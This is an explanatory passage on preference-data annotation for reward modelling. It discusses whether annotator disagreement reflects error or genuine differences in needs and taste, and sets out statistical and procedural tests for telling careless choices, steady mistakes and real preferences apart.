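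The case against treating disagreement as label error is strongest when the better answer depends on the annotator's own needs. One person in Zhang and colleagues' data had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and asked for an explanation. Both answers explained it, at different technical levels, and a beginner and a physicist could reasonably choose differently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared answers to their own past questions. They preferred the answer that used their personal details 38.7% of the time and the one without them 41.9%, and otherwise saw little difference. AI judges picked the personalised answer much more often, but it would make little sense to treat the users' choices as label errors, because the answers were for them.

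Political questions and refusals are harder because annotators may hold firm and opposite views about whether a chatbot should answer, but a company that offers one model needs one policy. The company can overrule some annotators without claiming that they misread the answers.

### Tests that separate dissent from error

Developers can estimate how much disagreement comes from stable differences between annotators by showing them some pairs again. Suppose a pair splits annotators 60–40 in favor of response A. If everyone has a firm preference, everyone repeats their choice. If each person chooses at random with a 60% chance of picking A, they repeat their choice 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A repeat rate of 68%, the figure in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, would mean that stable differences between people explain about a third of the variation ((0.68 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.33).

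*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found more disagreement among annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice. This suggests their disagreement comes more from indecision than from firm preferences.

Another test is to reword the content and see whether an annotator's rating changes. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request to sabotage a reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request. Across three sets of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

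A developer could also check whether an annotator's dissent follows a pattern, by looking for a tendency in half of the person's labels and testing it on the other half. Suppose someone's dissents in the first half usually favor the shorter answer. In the second half, they dissent 40 times and pick the shorter answer 28 times. That is 2.5 standard errors above an even split, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. But a consistent habit need not reflect values. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) studied four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another. One used "neutral" most often and another "contradiction", on a task where personal taste should matter little.

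Steady mistakes and real differences look alike in all of these tests. To separate them, a developer can show the annotator a checked fact and ask again:

| Test | Careless choice | Steady mistake | Different taste or need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair, weeks later | often changes | stays | stays |
| Same content, reworded | often changes | usually stays | usually stays |
| Predicting later dissent | little better than chance | works | works |
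| Showing a checked fact | may change | should change | stays |

Asking people for their reasons is less informative, because participants in Wu's experiment confidently justified choices they had never made. Annotators may also read the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive and another takes it to mean informative, they will answer different questions, and consistency tests won't reveal it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators to find such cases, and clearer instructions may then resolve the disagreement.

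The MultiPref annotators to whom RE-PO assigned low reliability would be good people to test. If they make the same choices again, and their disagreements with other annotators still follow a pattern after a fact check, the developer should restore their weight or model their preferences separately.
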